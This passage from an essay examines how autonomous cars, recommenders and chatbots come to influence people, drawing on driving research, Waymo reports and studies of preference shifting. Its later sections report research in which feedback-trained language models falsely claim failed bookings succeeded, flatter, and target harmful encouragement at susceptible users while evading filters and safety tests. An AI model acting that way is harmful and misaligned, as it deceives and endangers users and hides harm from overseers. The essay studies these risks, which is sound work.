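The lane change isn't proven safe at 0.1 either, because the search can get stuck at a local optimum and miss a collision that a better search would find. The researchers suspect it got stuck this way at the intersection. But a driver whose true preferences deviate in exactly the most dangerous direction must be rare, and a real car would replan as soon as the driver did something unexpected. The thresholds show that the manoeuvres can fail, but not how likely a crash is.

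### Charging the car for inconvenience

Even a perfect driver model leaves open how much the driver's interests should count. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that planners of the 2016 kind make cars cut people off or inch forward to go first. Dragan, who worked on those planners, is one of the co-authors. Their solution is to charge the car for making the human worse off than in some alternative situation. They write it in terms of costs; with the signs reversed to give rewards, it is

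$$R_R = R_{\text{self}} - \lambda_c \max\{0,\; R_H^{\text{alt}} - R_H\}$$

$R_{\text{self}}$ is the car's ordinary reward function, $R_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the best the human could have done in the alternative, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of courtesy. The car earns nothing for leaving the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this by the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They consider three alternatives:

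- the autonomous car is not on the road
- the autonomous car acts only to help the human
- the autonomous car carries on with what it was doing

The choice makes no difference for cutting in, because the human keeps driving at the same speed in all three. In simulation, a car with no courtesy term merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap, and it merged behind the human when the human was driving faster.

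In the backing-up example, the choice of alternative can determine what the car does. The table is for the car from the worked example that scores higher when the human holds back, with the courtesy term added. It shows how far that car moves if the alternative is a car that stands still or a helpful one that backs up by half a unit. Negative numbers mean reversing.

| Weight on courtesy ($\lambda_c$) | Alternative: car stands still | Alternative: car backs up 0.5 |
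|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A modest weight on courtesy makes the car less pushy in both columns. If inconvenience is measured against a car that stands still, no weight is large enough to make the car back up, because it gets no credit for doing better than standing still. Standing still does count as an inconvenience when the comparison is a helpful car, so a large enough weight makes the car reverse.

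Sun and colleagues also saw an autonomous car back up, in a simulation with three vehicles. An obstacle blocked the autonomous car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where a human was approaching. When courtesy had a high enough weight, the autonomous car backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out in front of the human. The researchers had made it courteous only to the human driver, and its move inconvenienced the car behind. They doubt that this would be practical on real roads.

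They also checked whether people drive as if their reward functions included a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes from video recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to learn two reward functions by inverse reinforcement learning, one with a courtesy feature and one without. On the other 53, the function with the courtesy feature produced paths that were closer to the drivers' actual paths and left more room for the driver behind.

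An extra feature always helps a model fit the data it learns from, so the relevant test is the result on the 53 lane changes left out of training. That result doesn't show why the drivers behaved as they did. Someone who leaves a generous gap may be protecting their own rear bumper, and if the other features capture that motive poorly, the courtesy feature might pick it up. The result also doesn't show how courteous a car should be, since Sun and colleagues warn that a function copied from human drivers may not be what people want a car to optimise. The courtesy term also relies on the same kind of driver model as the planner. If that model is wrong about what bothers a driver, the term will lead the car to avoid the wrong things.

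### Assertive robotaxis

Commercial robotaxis now face these problems daily. Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", Waymo product director Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2025). He said that this was necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley's article, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, also describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

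Pedestrians encounter the same behaviour. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crossing before a pedestrian in front of it had finished crossing. Waymo said that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable, which is closer to the advice of Karabag and colleagues than to being unpredictable.

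Nobody can tell from the outside whether these cars influence people in the sense used here. A car may creep because its planner predicts that a pedestrian will hurry or a driver will wait, but a car following a fixed rule, like the one Google's engineers wrote by 2011, would look the same. Bindley does not report which kind of planner Waymo uses. Waymo does build models of human drivers. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxi*, describes one called ReD, which is meant to help the cars avoid accidents.

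Waymo, whose cars drive assertively, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The figure covers all of the cars' driving, so it can't show whether assertiveness made them safer or less safe.

Some people on the road do not intend to give way. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car dropped back into line. Later that month, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing this and other incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company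 then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update, because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic.

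## What the example implies for AI systems that steer people

A hopeful reading of the backing-up example is that a machine that models people can coordinate with them and invent signals they understand. A more worrying reading is that a system with a model of people, and a reward that depends on their behaviour, will find ways to change that behaviour. It needs no concept of persuasion for this, and nothing in its reward leads it to tell anyone. The same planner fits both readings, because flipping one sign in the worked example turned a car that helps the driver into one that hinders them.

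### The hopeful story

In 2020 Quanta Magazine gave a hopeful account of the example in an article about Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It said that self-driving cars at four-way stops "developed the habit of backing up a bit" to signal drivers to go ahead, and presented this as a case of robots inventing behaviour that resolves ambiguity. The manoeuvre came from a planner in a simulator, not from a car on a real road, and researchers had rewarded the planner for getting the human to go first. "Habit" is also the wrong word, because the planner works out each manoeuvre afresh and keeps nothing from earlier encounters.

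The article used the example to illustrate Russell's wider programme. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do. In Quanta's illustration, a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The room's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, and not booking is worth 0. If all values in that range are equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because Harriet turns the room down whenever its value is negative. A robot that is unsure what she wants therefore does better by leaving the decision to her.

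The backing-up car instead had a definite objective from its designers and treated its model of the driver as certain. The probing car comes closer to working this way, since it was unsure what kind of driver it faced and learned from the driver's reactions, but it used what it learned to pursue its own driving reward.

Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that when machines and people share the task of working out what the person wants, the mathematics produces "emergent conventions for communicating preference information". He also writes that algorithms that choose social media content will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He lists among the open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The hotel example, in which a robot asks Harriet for her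 decision, depends on solving that problem, because asking would no longer protect her if the robot could talk her into loving expensive rooms.

The newer paper *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* supports the hopeful reading, though it concerns responsiveness more than invented signals. It compared a car that responded to drivers much as a human would with cars that always or never yielded. Drivers had better experiences and less stress with the responsive car. That car had learned from human driving data, so its signals were ones people already used.

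### Actions, beliefs and preferences

A system can aim to change a person's actions, beliefs or preferences. If a car backs away from an intersection and a human driver enters it as a result, the car has changed the driver's action. A navigation app that falsely shows a road as closed changes the driver's belief. If months of racing videos give the driver a taste for speed, they change a preference, which also changes how the driver will judge the videos.

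The 2016 planner tries to influence only the driver's actions. Sadigh assumes in the thesis that the driver's reward parameters "remain fixed regardless of the robot's actions". This is unrealistic, but it means the planner uses the same $R_H$ to predict the driver's response to every candidate plan, so no plan can score well by changing what the driver wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how designers can deliberately hide an incentive from a system by having it optimise in a model where its outputs don't affect some part of the person. The system may still change that part by accident, but it won't plan to.

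Recommenders and chatbots that learn by trial and error from clicks or ratings have no such restriction. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that changes the user's beliefs and tastes. These systems may also interact with the same person for long enough to make such changes.

Once a system can change preferences, "maximise the person's reward" becomes ambiguous. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the person's reward function as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s$ and $\theta$:

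$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

To add up the person's reward over time, the designer has to choose which $\theta$ to use. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. He now scores each showing at −100, but after that change he would score it at +100. Suppose he scores doing nothing at 0 both before and after the change, and the system has three chances to show him such content.

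| Whose judgement counts | Score for showing it three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | Never show it |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always show it |
| Bob at the end | 300 | Always show it |

Using Bob's initial preferences looks safest here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep him one and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement follow the rule in the second row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the third row, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

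The paper compares eight objectives and finds problems with all of them. The most cautious lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, this forbids the system from doing anything. We also can't judge from the numbers alone whether the influence is acceptable, because they would equally well describe a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics, which most people would welcome.

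Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Bob in the second row, where converting him brings a gain only from the third step, but it encourages clickbait, because the user clicks now and loses trust only later.

### A recommender that moves its users

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested the problem in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Dragan had also worked on the 2016 car. The simulation represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to that direction. All users started near 130 degrees, and their preferences then drifted towards ones that they expected the recommended content to satisfy.

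The researchers also made users' choices less random in some parts of the circle, particularly around 270 degrees. Predictable users are easier to serve, so a recommender could gain by moving users to those parts. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise total engagement over time. The table shows how the recommended content scored on average by three standards over 1,000 simulated interactions. The last column uses the preferences that users would have developed if they had received random recommendations.

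| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored 31% higher on engagement than the short-term one, so a company that measured only engagement would have seen an improvement. But judged by the preferences users started with, its recommendations had slightly negative value.

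For the third recommender, the researchers added the other two standards to the reward, which reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised version. The third recommender's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since it was trained on those measures. More usefully, the remedy worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from recorded choices, which is all that a real company would have.

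Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a setting in which shifting preferences would benefit the system. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting happens in practice, so Russell's claim about social media looks too strong for the evidence at the time.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) collects evidence from real platforms. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both experiments show that platforms affect people, but neither shows influence in the sense used here, which is an algorithm selecting content because it would change people.

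### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same incentive in language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, training made highly rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

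Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with extreme political opinions, and in therapy-like conversations it encouraged violence or drug use when people wanted encouragement.

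The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice, even though targeting increased its reward only slightly. Suppose that 98 of 100 users reward good advice and two reward harmful encouragement, with 1 point for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Giving everyone good advice earns 96 points, giving everyone encouragement earns −96, and giving each group what it rewards earns 100.

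Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

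No real people took part. Williams and colleagues also admit that one of their settings was unrealistic, because users who took harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real users rewarding harmful responses.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations with a language model for ones with the potential to disempower the user. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when this potential was moderate or severe. We don't know how the same people would have rated a better response, so the study doesn't show that they preferred the harmful part. But it does suggest that training on such ratings could make a model more likely to disempower users.

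Other recent work tests whether chatbots can change people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chatbots are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in laboratory studies, but that evidence from everyday use remains limited. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change, since a model can use many tactics that don't work or change someone's mind without using any.

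*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the closest parallel to the backing-up car. Researchers gave conversational agents a hidden objective but no instructions about tactics. Like the car, the agents found their own way to pursue the goal people had given them, and they steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

This complicates Russell's hope that learning about human preferences will keep machines safe. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such learning, but concedes that a model that has learned a person's values and weaknesses can also predict which arguments would persuade that person. Russell's proposal guards against manipulation of this kind only if the machine has no goal besides the person's own.

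### Is backing up manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four elements that definitions of manipulation tend to draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The backing-up car had an incentive, because its reward rose when the human went first. It also had intent in the paper's sense, which requires only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects an objective, not that it has a mind. The car's planner calculates the driver's response explicitly, so it meets this test more clearly than a chatbot does.

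Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A driver at the intersection doesn't know about the extra term in the car's reward function, but they can see the car back up, and the obvious interpretation, that it is letting them go first, is correct. The driver also gets through sooner, so there is no apparent harm to them. Backing up is therefore influence but not manipulation, unless all intentional influence counts as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed. By that definition, software that orders maths exercises to help students learn would also be manipulative.

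Blocking two lanes is closer to coercion, which the paper describes as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. Whether it is coercion depends on how acceptable it is for the driver to stay behind the car. The driver can see that the car is in the way, but a person can know that something is steering them and still be unable to do much about it. The case therefore illustrates a warning in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) against linking manipulation too closely to covertness.

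Probing comes closest to manipulation of the three manoeuvres, although its purpose was to find out whether a driver was paying attention. A car that nudges into the next lane looks as if it is about to merge. The driver can't tell that it is also testing them, and a distracted driver is put at slightly more risk. The impression is partly accurate, since the car may complete the merge if the driver makes room. The planner doesn't represent what the driver believes, so it can't intend to deceive them in the usual sense, but it still tests them without their consent.

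### No neutral way to drive

Defenders of the 2016 planner can reply that every car on the road affects other drivers, "whether the car is aware of it or not", as Sadigh and colleagues put it. A car that waits indefinitely at a stop sign holds up the people behind it, and leaving them out of its model doesn't make it neutral. Similarly, even the recommender that maximised immediate engagement shifted users' preferences, and a company can't prevent such shifts by declining to measure them.

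This is a good argument for predicting how people will respond, but not for rewarding a system for getting a particular response. A car that ignores its effects on other drivers may make someone brake, but it won't search through possible manoeuvres for the one that makes them brake hardest. Removing the explicit reward for influence isn't enough, though, because the car rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly still cut in. To prevent this, a designer has to give the effect on the other person some weight, as the courtesy term does.

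### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The car and the driver meet for a few seconds, but someone may talk to the same chatbot for months. A system can't learn a strategy that takes longer than the period over which it is trained, so one trained on short encounters can't learn to change people's beliefs or tastes slowly. It can still learn to harm them in other ways. The models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to lie and flatter in conversations of one or two turns. Training over ten turns didn't make this behavior noticeably worse, because the training was too unstable.

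The driver's reaction also provides a check that a chatbot user's reaction may not. If the car backs up and the driver stays put, the plan has failed, and the planner replans from there. When a recommender changes what someone likes, their satisfaction afterwards counts as success, so if Bob said he enjoyed the conspiracy theories, the system would appear to have done well.

Other road users can see a car reverse, and researchers can film it, even if they can't tell why it reversed. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private. If a chatbot treats 98% of people well, testers who pose as ordinary users will probably miss how it treats the rest, and each person it harms sees only their own conversation.

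Engineers could open the 2016 planner, read the term that gave a reward when the human went first, and delete it. They could also inspect the response it predicted for each plan. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings knows what it rewarded, but the strategies that training produced are spread across billions of numerical weights. Asking the model to write out its reasoning is an unreliable substitute. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models' written reasoning almost always included a justification of harmful advice as good for the user.
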